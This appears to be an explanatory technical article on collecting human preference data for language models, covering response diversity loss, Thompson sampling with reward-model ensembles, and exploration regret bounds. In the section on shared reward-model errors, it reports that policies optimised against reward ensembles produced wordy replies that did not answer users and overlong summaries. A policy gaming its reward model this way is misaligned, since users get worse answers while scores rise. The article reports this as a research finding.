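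The average distance fell from 0.32 for the base model, which has had no training as an assistant, to 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. Most of this loss came before preference training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, removed 38% of the base model's variety, DPO removed another 23 percentage points, and a final stage of reinforcement learning removed 5. In the Think model, which reasons at length before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% and DPO only 4 points more. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the training data, because the Think model's example answers came from only two models. The results do not support blaming preference training for the whole loss, but it can still remove a lot of variety when much remains after supervised fine-tuning.

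Another of their measures estimates how many distinct kinds of response the 16 samples contain. It fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 on average, and to 1.3 on a set of school mathematics problems. As a rough illustration, two completely different kinds of response would score 1.8 if they occurred 72% and 28% of the time. A passive pair would then contain one of each 40% of the time, compared with about 14% at a score of 1.3.

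On creative writing, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This is a problem for the check in passive sampling that redraws a response if it matches the first, because two responses can pass it and still give the same answer in different words.

Some of this narrowing is desirable, since a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers by looking only at correct answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, the finished models' stories were much more alike than the base model's, but an automated judge preferred them more than 97% of the time.

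Preference training can narrow responses even when raters have only a slight preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms that the reference policy uses equally often, where 51% of raters prefer one of them. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is log(51/49), or 0.04, and the formula for the best policy divides this gap by β. The trained policy uses the preferred word 60% of the time with β = 0.1, and 98% of the time with β = 0.01. The paper puts typical values of β between these two. If 60% of raters preferred the word, the policy would use it 98% of the time even with β = 0.1.

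*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found exceptions to the general pattern. On some datasets, the output of some models is more varied than the text it is meant to match. The paper also found that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety.

### Restoring variety

Raising the token temperature often doesn't make responses more varied. In story-writing tests, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that top-p had no discernible effect on variety and that temperature had a notable effect on only one model, a supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo.

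Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a similar problem with the values that responses express. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. People's choices ranged widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. Nearly all of the models' English responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression. At a temperature of 1, averaged across models, a set of four responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Tests at temperatures of 0 and 0.5 showed no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values.

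To remedy this, they had the model write all four responses at once instead of drawing them independently, so that the candidates depended on one another. They also told it that the responses should "represent diverse values". The two figures rose to 60% and 53%, so the models could evidently write such responses but didn't by default.

The team then tested whether this improved what a model could learn. It built three datasets from the same prompts: one with independent samples from a single Llama model, one with samples from 21 models, and one with sets of responses that the single Llama model wrote together. An automated judge chose the response that better matched a given value, and the team trained models on those choices. Models trained on either kind of independent sample beat the originals only about as often as chance, while those trained on the sets written together won about 70–90%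 of the time. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so these win rates measure how well the models learned the judge's criterion, and people might notice a smaller change. Still, one model with a better prompt did surprisingly more than 21 models sampled independently. Zhang and colleagues then used this method to collect 233,319 human comparisons.

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) found a similar benefit when models learn from their own successful attempts, without preference data. With 16 attempts per task, two methods that deliberately varied the attempts reached success rates of 45% and 44%. Training on independent samples gave 35%, slightly below the untrained model's 37%.

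Other remedies change the training. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes DivPO, which favours preferred responses that are also unusual, and versions of DPO that allow similarly good responses to tie. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the standard measures against mode collapse, such as a stronger KL penalty and stopping training early, but argues that they don't remove its cause. Ordinary training reinforces common responses more often simply because they are common, so the paper proposes dividing each reward by the response's probability. These methods can keep more kinds of response available to raters, but choosing which of them are worth comparing still requires a separate rule.

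## Thompson sampling with pairs of responses

Boltzmann selection is equally likely to choose a well-tested response and an untested one if their predicted rewards are the same. Thompson sampling avoids this by basing its randomness on the program's uncertainty about the rewards. It selects an untested response fairly often, but stops if comparisons show that the response is bad.

### Drawing one reward function

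To choose a single response, the program follows four steps:

1. Keep a posterior distribution over reward functions, given the choices recorded so far.
2. Draw one reward function at random from that distribution.
3. Score every candidate with the drawn function and show the one that scores highest.
4. Update the posterior with the feedback, and make a new draw for the next prompt.

For one round, the program acts as if the drawn function were true and picks the response that function ranks first. The chance of picking a given response is therefore the total posterior probability of the functions that rank it first, which is the probability that it is the best response. In the earlier example where A was either 1 point better than B or 1 point worse, Thompson sampling would pick A 73% of the time after one win and 95% of the time after three straight wins.

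The three-response example shows how this helps a neglected response. The true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0.2 and 1. Suppose the program has compared A and B many times and has almost no data on C, which has done badly so far. Its beliefs about the three rewards are independent normal distributions:

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | −0.5 | 1 |

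C has the lowest estimate, but its reward could plausibly be anywhere from about −2.5 to 1.5. It ranks first when its drawn reward beats the higher of the other two draws. That higher draw averages 0.205, with a standard deviation of 0.095. The gap between C's draw and this one therefore averages −0.705, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.095²) = 1.004, and

P(C ranks first) ≈ Φ(−0.705 / 1.004) ≈ 0.24,

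where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. B ranks first in about 70% of draws and A in about 6%.

Scoring all the candidates with one drawn function prevents near-copies of a response from ranking first more often just because there are many of them. Suppose the model had written ten near-copies of C. Their rewards are uncertain but almost identical, so a single drawn function scores them all high or all low, and one of them ranks first about 24% of the time, as before. If the program drew a separate reward for each copy, one of the ten would rank first more than 90% of the time, because there would be ten chances to draw a high number.

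### Two draws for a pair

A rater needs two responses to compare. Double Thompson sampling gets them from two separate draws. In the version that Dwaracherla and colleagues use for language models, the program works like this:

1. Generate N candidates.
2. Draw a reward function and take the candidate it ranks first.
3. Draw a second reward function and take the candidate it ranks first.
4. If the two are the same, redraw the second function until it gives a different response. After 30 failed attempts, pick the second response uniformly at random.

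The last step makes a big difference. Two draws without it would give the same response twice in about 55% of cases, usually B with B. With it, whenever B comes first, the program keeps drawing until A or C wins, and C wins 0.241/0.299, or 81%, of those contests. Adding up the three ways in which C can enter the pair gives

P(C in the pair) = 0.241 + 0.701 × 0.241/0.299 + 0.058 × 0.241/0.942 ≈ 0.82.

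The three terms cover the draws in which C, B and A come first, respectively. The rater sees B with C 79% of the time, A with B 18%, and A with C 3%. So most comparisons are between B, which has the highest estimate, and C, the only response likely to overtake it. With the same estimates, Boltzmann selection at τ = 0.2 would show C in only 8% of pairs, and a rule that always chose the two responses with the highest estimates would never show C.

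A single comparison changes these shares. Under the program's beliefs, C has about a 64% chance of losing to B. A loss cuts C's chance of being best from 24% to about 14%, and its share of pairs from 82% to about 68%. A win raises them to about 43% and 93%.

The next table follows C over a longer period, assuming that its true reward is about −0.5. The precision of a belief is 1 divided by its variance. Each comparison adds roughly p(1 − p) to the precision, where p is the chance that B wins. Here p is 67%, so each comparison adds about 0.22.

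| Comparisons of C with B | Standard deviation for C | C ranks first in a draw | Pairs that include C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24% | 82% |
| 14 | 0.5 | 8% | 55% |
| 46 | 0.3 | 1.2% | 14% |
| 108 | 0.2 | 0.07% | 0.9% |

The mean is the same in every row, so the falling share comes entirely from the loss of uncertainty.

In the example, though, C's true reward is 1, so the comparisons tend to raise its estimate. Suppose the belief settles at a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. C then appears in every pair, and another response almost never wins a redraw. The program therefore falls back on choosing A or B at random, with an average regret of 0.45 per comparison. Because the two responses must be different, the regret can't fall to zero even when the program has found the best one.

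### The original algorithm

The name comes from *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016), whose algorithm has no reward functions. For each pair of responses, the algorithm keeps a distribution over the probability that one beats the other. After w wins and l losses, this is a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and l + 1, which starts flat and narrows around the true win rate. In the earlier example of the stuck program, C had lost once to A and had never been compared with B. C beats A in 25% of draws from these distributions and beats B in 50%, so it beats both in one draw out of eight.

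The first response is the one that beats the most others in the draw. To choose the second, the algorithm makes new draws of each response's chance of beating the first and picks the response with the highest draw. Because it works with win probabilities, the algorithm can also handle circular preferences.

The algorithm may also pair a response with itself, which Wu and Liu want it to do once it has found the winner. To stop it from settling on a poor response too early, they combine random sampling with confidence bounds, which exclude responses that are unlikely to be the winner and opponents that almost certainly beat the first response.

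In their example of what can happen without these exclusions, one response beats every other 50.1% of the time, and a second loses narrowly to it but beats all the rest every time. In most draws, the second response wins more contests than the first, because the first's true win rates are all close to 50%. The program can therefore keep choosing the wrong response for a long time.

With the exclusions, the algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) points out that regret also grows with the number of winners, because the algorithm breaks ties at random and so tends to keep exploring every potential winner.

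### Approximating the beliefs

With a large reward model, Thompson sampling has to draw from an approximate posterior. Dwaracherla and colleagues represented this posterior with an ensemble of ten small networks, called heads. The language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and each head converts that list into a reward. To draw a reward function, the program picks one head at random.

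All ten heads learn from the same choices, so their differences have to come from elsewhere. Each head starts from different random weights, and a penalty discourages training from moving the weights far from their starting values. Where data is plentiful, it outweighs the penalty and the heads' scores converge. Where data is scarce, each head still gives roughly the arbitrary score it started with, and the spread of these scores represents the uncertainty.

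Randomised prior functions serve the same purpose more directly. The program pairs each trainable network with a second network whose random weights never change, and adds their outputs. With training, the first network learns to correct for the second where there is data, but elsewhere the sums still differ because the fixed networks differ.

Ten heads are a coarse approximation to a posterior. If they were independent draws from the beliefs in the example, there would be a 6% chance that none of them ranked C first. Double Thompson sampling would then show C only through its random fallback. The chance rises to 42% once C's probability of being best has fallen to 8%. In practice, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that performance improved with the number of heads but levelled off at around ten. This may be because the program trains the heads again after every batch, so a response that no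 head ranks first now may be ranked first by one later.

Epistemic neural networks are a more general way to represent this uncertainty. Such a network takes an extra, randomly drawn input, z. Each value of z gives a different reward function, and the variation between these functions represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is the special case in which z is the index of a head. Another version, the epinet, is a small network attached to a large one. Its z is a list of random numbers, so it can produce unlimited reward functions instead of ten.

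*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tested Thompson sampling on artificial bandit problems and found that an epinet outperformed large ensembles with far less computing power. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), Osband, Asghari and colleagues attached an epinet to BERT, an older language model, and used the epinet to choose which examples to label. They matched BERT's normal performance on a text-classification task with half the labels. Neither experiment involved preferences between responses, so they show only that epinets can produce useful uncertainty estimates.

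*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* also explains why accurate predictions of single outcomes are not enough. Suppose every slot machine in a row pays out half the time, except the last, which either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. Predicting one pull at a time gives every machine a 50% chance of paying, but predicting two pulls together gives the last machine a 50% chance of paying twice and the others 25%. The joint prediction identifies the machine worth trying, and one pull shows whether it is the best or the worst. A learner with only single-pull predictions has to find that machine by luck, so its regret grows with the number of machines.

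Researchers have tried other substitutes for the posterior. Some train a separate set of small adjustments to the language model for each member of the ensemble. Others switch off random parts of one network each time they use it, or fit a normal distribution around the best parameter values. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several common methods and found that the size of the underlying model and how it was initialised mattered most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models, and the paper suggests that much of it would have done better by starting from models already trained to predict rewards.

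One of its measures counts pairs of responses that the model ranks in the wrong order even though their reward ranges do not overlap. Thompson sampling rarely corrects such a mistake when a good response is ranked too low, because the draws almost never favour that response.

### When all the heads are wrong together

The spread between heads is a good guide to uncertainty only if the heads make different errors. Suppose the correct standard deviation for C's score is 1, but the heads are so similar that their scores for C have a standard deviation of only 0.2. C then appears in 0.9% of pairs instead of 82%. With only ten heads, the chance that none ranks C first is over 99%.

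Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how often reward models share their errors. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. They repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about responses from an optimised policy. On summarisation and helpfulness tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different responses best out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models built from the same pretrained model were more likely to overestimate the same responses.

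Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles with shared pretraining. Both beat single models, but neither eliminated the problem. In one example, every reward model in an ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user. Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimising against ensembles still led to overlong summaries and formulaic answers.

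Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a matching result for policies trained on an ensemble's average reward. The effect of independent errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models. But if the models share a bias, adding more of them doesn't remove it, and the policy converges to the one that is best according to the biased reward.

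Both papers are about training on an ensemble's rewards, but the concern also applies to using its disagreement to choose comparisons. It may be worse for small heads on one language model, since they share everything except their last few layers. Thompson sampling does correct some shared errors. If every head overrates a response, the program shows it, raters reject it, and its score falls, provided the heads can distinguish it from better responses. But the program doesn't show a response that every head underrates, so only comparisons of similar responses can correct that error. Exploration based on disagreement is therefore better at exposing bad responses that the heads overrate than at finding good ones they underrate.

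### The 2024 experiment

Dwaracherla and colleagues ran the original test of double Thompson sampling on language models. They took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset of requests for help. In each round, the program drew 32 prompts, and Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each. A selection rule picked two of the 100, and a simulated rater chose between them. The program then trained its reward model on the most recent 3,200 comparisons.

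The experiment compared passive sampling and Boltzmann selection with two rules that used the ten heads, variance-maximising selection and double Thompson sampling.

The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human choices. It matched about 75% of human choices not used in training. It picked winners at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its answers varied. When given the same pair of responses twice, it picked the same winner about 62% of the time on average, roughly as often as a rater with a 75% chance of picking one particular response each time. The learning signal was therefore noisy.

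To measure progress, the team sampled 100 responses from Gemini Nano to each of 2,048 new prompts and used best-of-N to select one per prompt. The win rate was the simulated rater's average probability of preferring the selected response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The team repeated the experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results.

Double Thompson sampling achieved the highest win rate. It needed roughly 3,000 comparisons to match the result of 30,000 passive ones. The proportional saving in data seemed to grow as the target rose, although the team called the curves showing this inconclusive. Performance eventually levelled off under all four rules, which the team attributed to the limited capacity of the small reward networks.

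Variance-maximising selection did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The paper suggests that this is because variance-maximising selection chooses responses for the information they provide, whether or not that information helps to find good responses. For example, it may keep refining its estimate of a response that earlier comparisons have already shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling stops showing such a response, as it does with C in the table above.

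Boltzmann selection worked best at low temperatures and did about as well as passive sampling at very high ones. So extra randomness did not help by itself, and the advantage of double Thompson sampling must have come from something else.

To test whether ten networks simply predict choices better than one, the team trained both kinds of reward model on 40,000 comparisons. They were about equally good at predicting single choices, but the ten networks were much better at predicting several choices together. If A is equally likely to be 1 point better or 1 point worse than B, a single estimate gives A a 50% chance of winning each comparison and a 25% chance of winning two in a row. A model that represents the uncertainty gives A a 30% chance of winning both, because the first win is evidence that A is better. The test results make it more plausible that the advantage came from representing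 uncertainty rather than from better average predictions.

### A mistake that Boltzmann selection never corrected

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tracked the reward model's predictions for one prompt. The model eventually favoured one response under double Thompson sampling and a different one under Boltzmann selection. The simulated rater preferred the first to the second 57.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.3.

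Under both rules, the reward model sometimes ranked the two responses in the wrong order. With double Thompson sampling, the estimated probability of preferring the better response fell below 50%, but the upper end of its uncertainty range stayed above 50%. The estimate later recovered and ended above 50%. With Boltzmann selection, the prediction was still wrong after 40,000 comparisons.

This looks like the story of A, B and C, but it differs in two ways. First, the prompt came from the evaluation set, so neither program could correct itself by showing these two responses to the rater. The corrections must have come from comparisons on other prompts. Second, the preference was narrow. Even someone comparing these two responses directly would need about 180 answers before a 57.5% win rate was two standard errors above 50%. The example illustrates how recovery can happen, but we can't tell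 from one prompt how common it is.

### Limits of the experiment

The most obvious limitation is that a simulated rater both provided the feedback and judged the final results. The experiment shows that double Thompson sampling learned this rater's preferences efficiently, but real people may react to features that don't affect the simulator's ratings.

The language model also stayed fixed, and only the heads on top of it learned. The 100 candidates for any prompt therefore always came from the same distribution, and a better reward model could only improve the choice among responses that Gemini Nano would already write. This made the experiment easier to interpret, but it left out one of the main difficulties of online training, which is that candidates change and often become more alike.

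A third limit is the use of best-of-N for evaluation. Generating 100 responses for every answer would be expensive in a real product, and using the reward model to train a policy instead may help less. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the highest average reward possible for a given KL divergence from the original model, while DPO and two common reinforcement-learning methods fell well short of that maximum.

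### What later work changed

Later systems removed the second limit by training the language model during data collection. Liu and colleagues' agent, SEA, combined this with Thompson sampling. Asghari and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2024 experiment, also trained the model this way, but they replaced double Thompson sampling with variance-maximising selection. They also replaced the ten heads with a hundred that use randomised prior functions.

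The most direct challenge to double Thompson sampling is *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). The team tested double Thompson sampling as a way to build a dataset for training other models. For each prompt, 30 models from 12 families each wrote a response, a selection rule picked two, and a large Qwen model judged which was better. They then used each rule's dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

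The table shows improvements over the starting model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks. The team treats differences of at least 0.008 as meaningful on these benchmarks, and at least 0.02 on the reward-model benchmark. The last two columns give the judge's average scores, out of 5, for the responses in each dataset.

| Selection rule | DPO | Reward model | Chosen response | Rejected response |
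|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs in both tests. It found good responses, as the scores show, but it usually paired one excellent response with another. Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give a weak training signal because the two responses differ so little.

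They also propose the reversed version in the last row, which takes the highest-ranked response from the first draw and the lowest-ranked from the second. With the beliefs about A, B and C from the start of the section, C would appear in about 79% of pairs, nearly the same share as before. But as the program becomes sure that C is bad, double Thompson sampling stops showing it, while the reversed version includes it in almost every pair as the example of a poor response.

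The reversed version's advantage for DPO is large and held up in repeated runs. Its advantage for reward models is doubtful, because it averaged +0.277 over five runs with different seeds, almost the same as the single result for random pairs. Double Thompson sampling's weakness depends partly on the training method, since it did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, than with DPO itself, although it needed large datasets to do so.

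The implementation also differs from the 2024 one. It gives each response a range, equal to the average score of the heads plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation, and draws each reward independently and uniformly from its range. Drawing independently loses the correlations between similar responses that a shared reward function preserves. Rewards also can't fall outside their ranges. If the multiple were 1, C's range would run from −1.5 to 0.5, and C would rank first in 15% of draws instead of 24%. A would never rank first, because its range ends where B's begins.

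The results of the two experiments can both be correct because the experiments measured success differently. The 2024 program used its comparisons to pick the best of 100 responses from one model, which required distinguishing good responses from slightly better ones. The 2026 experiment used the comparisons to train a separate model, which benefited from clear contrasts. Double Thompson sampling suits the first task much better than the second.

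## Optimism compared with randomised methods: what has been proved

Thompson sampling shows an uncertain response with some probability, while an optimistic rule shows it every time until there is enough data to rule it out.

In the earlier example, the beliefs about A, B and C have means of 0, 0.2 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 1. A typical optimistic rule scores each response by its upper confidence bound, a value that the true reward is unlikely to exceed. If the bound is two standard deviations above the mean, A scores 0.2, B 0.4 and C 1.5, so the program picks C. If C really is bad and its mean stays at −0.5, it loses the highest score after about 18 comparisons with B. At that point, Thompson sampling would still rank C first in about 6% of draws.

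Theorists usually judge such rules by how cumulative regret grows with T, the number of rounds. A common target is growth proportional to √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average regret per round.

### Uncertainty about a difference

A rater's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the program has to track its uncertainty about pairs. Most proofs assume that rewards are linear. The program describes each prompt and response by a list of d numbers, φ, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. For a pair, the relevant list is the difference ψ = φ(first response) − φ(second response). The program adds up its past comparisons in a matrix,

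V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Its uncertainty about the reward difference for a new pair is then

width = c × √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ).

The multiplier c has to be large enough that the true difference almost certainly lies within this width of the estimate.

Suppose A, B and C are unrelated, so that each has its own number in the list, and both λ and c are 1. Before any comparisons, every pair has a width of 1.41. After 100 comparisons of A with B, the width for that pair is 0.10, but the width for A and C has only fallen to 1.23. Further comparisons of A with B would never bring the width for A and C below 1.22.

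Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, describe several optimistic rules built on this width. MaxPairUCB adds the width to the two estimated rewards and shows the pair with the highest total. If the estimates for A, B and C are 0, 0.2 and −0.5, the totals are 0.93 for B and C, 0.73 for A and C, and 0.30 for A and B. The rater therefore sees B and C. MaxInP discards responses that are no longer plausible winners, then shows the remaining pair with the largest width.

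MaxPairUCB can stop learning if its multiplier is too small. It can pair a response with itself, and B paired with itself totals 0.4. If the estimates didn't change, two comparisons of B with C would lower the total for B and C to 0.31. The program would then pair B with itself every time and learn nothing more. A larger multiplier prevents this but makes the program spend longer on bad responses. Li and colleagues note that optimistic methods usually need careful tuning of this multiplier.

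### Optimism in the training objective

These formulas need a fixed list of numbers for each response, whereas a language model changes its internal description of text as it trains. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, argue that it is extremely difficult to construct confidence intervals for arbitrary neural networks, let alone language models. Their method, VPO, avoids them by choosing the reward function r that minimises

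loss on the recorded choices − α × J*(r).

J*(r) is the highest KL-regularised reward any policy could achieve if r were correct, and α sets the strength of the optimism. Inflating the reward of a well-tested response raises the loss because it makes the recorded choices less probable, whereas inflating the reward of an untested response adds almost nothing to the loss.

There is a catch, because adding 10 to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged but raises J* by 10. VPO therefore requires rewards to average zero over responses from a fixed calibration policy. This also makes the method much simpler. In the formula behind DPO, r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and the best achievable value for a prompt is β log Z. Averaging both sides over the calibration responses makes the left side zero, which gives

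J*(r) = −β × average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over calibration responses.

The reward function has dropped out, and the program can train the policy directly on

DPO loss + αβ × average of log π(y) over calibration responses.

Minimising the extra term makes the calibration responses less probable, so the policy generates other responses more often. If the data is fixed, Cen and colleagues reverse the term's sign, which keeps the policy close to the calibration responses.

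Two other methods from 2024 are very similar. XPO, which Xie and colleagues proposed after showing how badly passive sampling can explore, changes one line of online DPO, adding a term that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy. They proved that, under certain conditions on how hard the problem is to explore, XPO can efficiently find a nearly optimal policy even when the reference policy rarely produces good responses. In a preliminary experiment, it matched versions of DPO with passive or improvised exploration while using significantly fewer comparisons. SELM, from *Self-Exploring Language Models*, also adds an optimistic term when fitting rewards, and it improved two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on standard tests of chat quality.

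All three methods are optimistic in training but still select responses at random. VPO samples both responses from the newly trained policy, while XPO samples one from that policy and the other from the reference policy. The sampling step does not check whether comparing these two responses would reduce the uncertainty that made the policy favour them.

### When optimism leads to the wrong comparison

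Li and Yan's *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* turns this gap into a proof. Their example has one prompt and three responses, a good one with a reward of 1 and two bad ones with rewards of 0. The reference policy and the first policy write all three equally often. The calibration policy writes the good response more than half the time. VPO then proceeds like this:

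1. In the first round, the chance that neither sampled response is the good one is (2/3)², or 4/9.
2. If that happens, the data concerns only the two bad responses. The good response could have any reward between 0 and the maximum allowed, r_max.
3. The program looks for the rewards that promise the largest improvement over the calibration policy. That policy mostly writes the good response, so the program gives the good response a reward of 0 and at least one of the bad ones a reward of r_max.
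4. The new policy writes the good response with a probability of at most 1/(2 + exp(r_max/β)).
5. The next round therefore almost always compares the bad responses again, which returns the program to step 2.

The program is right to treat the gap between the good response and the bad ones as uncertain. Its mistake is to respond by comparing the two bad ones with each other, which reveals nothing about that gap. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least 1/2 short of the best one, counting both reward and KL penalty, until round

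½ × exp(r_max/β).

With r_max = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds for β = 0.1 and about 243 million for β = 0.05. Changing α doesn't help.

The calibration policy makes this example rather artificial. The proof does not cover a calibration policy that produces the three responses equally often, and a developer who already had a policy that mostly produced the best response could simply sample from it.

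Sampling one response from the calibration policy is also the natural remedy, and XPO in effect does this with the reference policy. Li and Yan give a second example where this remedy also fails. The reference policy nearly always generates a poor response with reward 0. The other two responses have rewards r_max and r_max − 2, and it generates each with probability 1/κ.

Suppose r_max is 10 and κ is 1,000. The poor response is then one side of the comparison 99.8% of the time. It beats the best response about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second best about once in 3,000, so the program would need thousands of comparisons to tell those two apart. If it compared them directly, the better one would win 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the policy remains at least 0.01 short of the best until round κ or ½ × exp(r_max), whichever comes first. These numbers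 are much weaker than those in the first example, but the problem is realistic, because comparisons against a reference model far worse than the trained policy provide little information about which good response is better.

Their own method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and it recalibrates to the current policy in every round. The opponent therefore improves along with the policy. They prove that its regret grows no faster than about

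κ^β × T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in the number of responses, r_max and log T. At β = 0.1 the exponent of T is 0.52, barely more than the 0.5 of √T, and a κ of 1,000 only doubles the regret. At β = 1 the exponent is 0.67. Li and Yan conjecture that some slowing is the unavoidable price of removing exponential factors, but they leave open whether their rate is the best possible.

The result applies to a single prompt with a finite list of responses. The bound includes the square of the number of responses, so it is reasonable for three responses but too large to be informative for all the texts a language model could write. In the theorem's setting, the program also can't learn about one response from comparisons of similar ones, which is how real reward models handle so many responses.

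### Where Thompson sampling explores too little

Randomised methods have worst cases of their own. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions and direct rewards instead of comparisons. A safe action always has an expected reward of 0.5. The program starts with N equally likely theories about the other action. The true theory puts that action's reward at 1, and the others put it at 0.4 or less.

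Thompson sampling draws the true theory with probability 1/N and otherwise takes the safe action. Every theory predicts the same reward for the safe action, so taking it provides no evidence for or against any of them. The probability of never trying the better action in T rounds is (1 − 1/N)^T. With 1,000 theories and 1,000 rounds, that is 37%, and each round spent on the safe action adds 0.5 to the regret. Decoys stop a purely greedy program from finding the better action in the same way, but Thompson sampling eventually tries it.

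Whether this counts as a failure depends on how one measures regret. A worst-case guarantee must hold whichever theory is true, while a Bayesian guarantee covers only the average over the program's starting beliefs, assuming that those beliefs describe how the truth was chosen. If one try were enough to settle the question, the expected regret over 1,000 rounds in the example would be about 316 when the optimistic theory is true. Averaged over all 1,000 theories, it would be about 0.5, because the optimistic theory is rarely true.

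Zhang improves the worst case by adding a "feel-good" term to the posterior. In each round, the program multiplies each theory's weight by exp(λ × the highest reward the theory predicts), up to a cap. In the example, the true theory predicts a highest reward of 1 and the others predict 0.5, so the odds of the true theory rise by a factor of exp(λ/2) per round even when the program learns nothing. With λ = 1/√1000, the program has a 50% chance of trying the better action within about 160 rounds, compared with about 690 for plain Thompson sampling.

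Adding some optimism to a randomised method therefore fixes the problem. For linear rewards, it also improves the worst-case bound for Thompson sampling from order d^(3/2)√T to order d√T, which is ten times smaller when d is 100. The program then can't sample exactly from the altered posterior and has to use slower approximate methods, but a complicated model would need those anyway.

Li and colleagues extended this to comparisons. Their algorithm works like double Thompson sampling but doesn't force the two responses to differ. The feel-good term measures how far the best response would beat the opponent shown, because comparisons give information only about differences in quality between responses. The algorithm's regret is of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can guarantee a better order for this problem in the worst case.

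They also ran simulations of 2,500 rounds with 32 possible responses and between 5 and 15 features. Their method had much lower regret than MaxInP, MaxPairUCB and a third optimistic rule, even though they tuned each of the other methods over four settings. To their surprise, it did well even without the feel-good term. The term seems to matter in unlucky cases like the one with 1,000 theories, and randomly generated problems rarely resemble those.

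### Noise instead of bonuses

Some preference problems, such as steering a robot, involve a long sequence of actions, each of which changes what happens next. The program must then choose between whole policies, and finding the one with the highest uncertainty bonus can be computationally intractable even in small problems. Adding random noise to the estimated rewards is much easier, because the program then has an ordinary reward function and can use standard reinforcement learning to find a good policy for it.

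Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, study environments with a linear structure. Their algorithm adds noise to the fitted rewards and to the estimates of future reward, with more noise in directions that the data covers poorly. It runs in polynomial time under the Bradley-Terry model, and its worst-case regret grows in proportion to d³√T.

Zhang warns that perturbing past data would not help Thompson sampling in the example with 1,000 theories, because the past data concerns only the safe action. Wu and Sun avoid this problem by assuming linearity and making the noise large wherever data is scarce. Every round then has a fixed chance of producing an optimistic estimate, which is enough for the proof.

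Their program also requests a comparison only when randomly drawn reward functions differ enough on the pair. Ignoring constants, a million rounds with a comparison in each would give a regret of about 1,000. Requesting only 1,000 comparisons would raise it to about 32,000. An earlier lower bound shows that no method can improve on this trade-off as the number of rounds grows.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) drops the restriction to linear environments but still requires linear rewards. Its algorithm draws one reward function from a widened bell curve around the estimate, then calls any reinforcement-learning program that can find a nearly optimal policy for it. The regret is of order √(κd³T), where κ here measures how little a choice reveals when one response is far better. This reduces the dependence on d from d³ to d^(3/2),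 a factor of 1,000 when d is 100. Optimistic methods would remove another factor of √d, but their bounds assume that the program can solve the intractable search for the best bonus.

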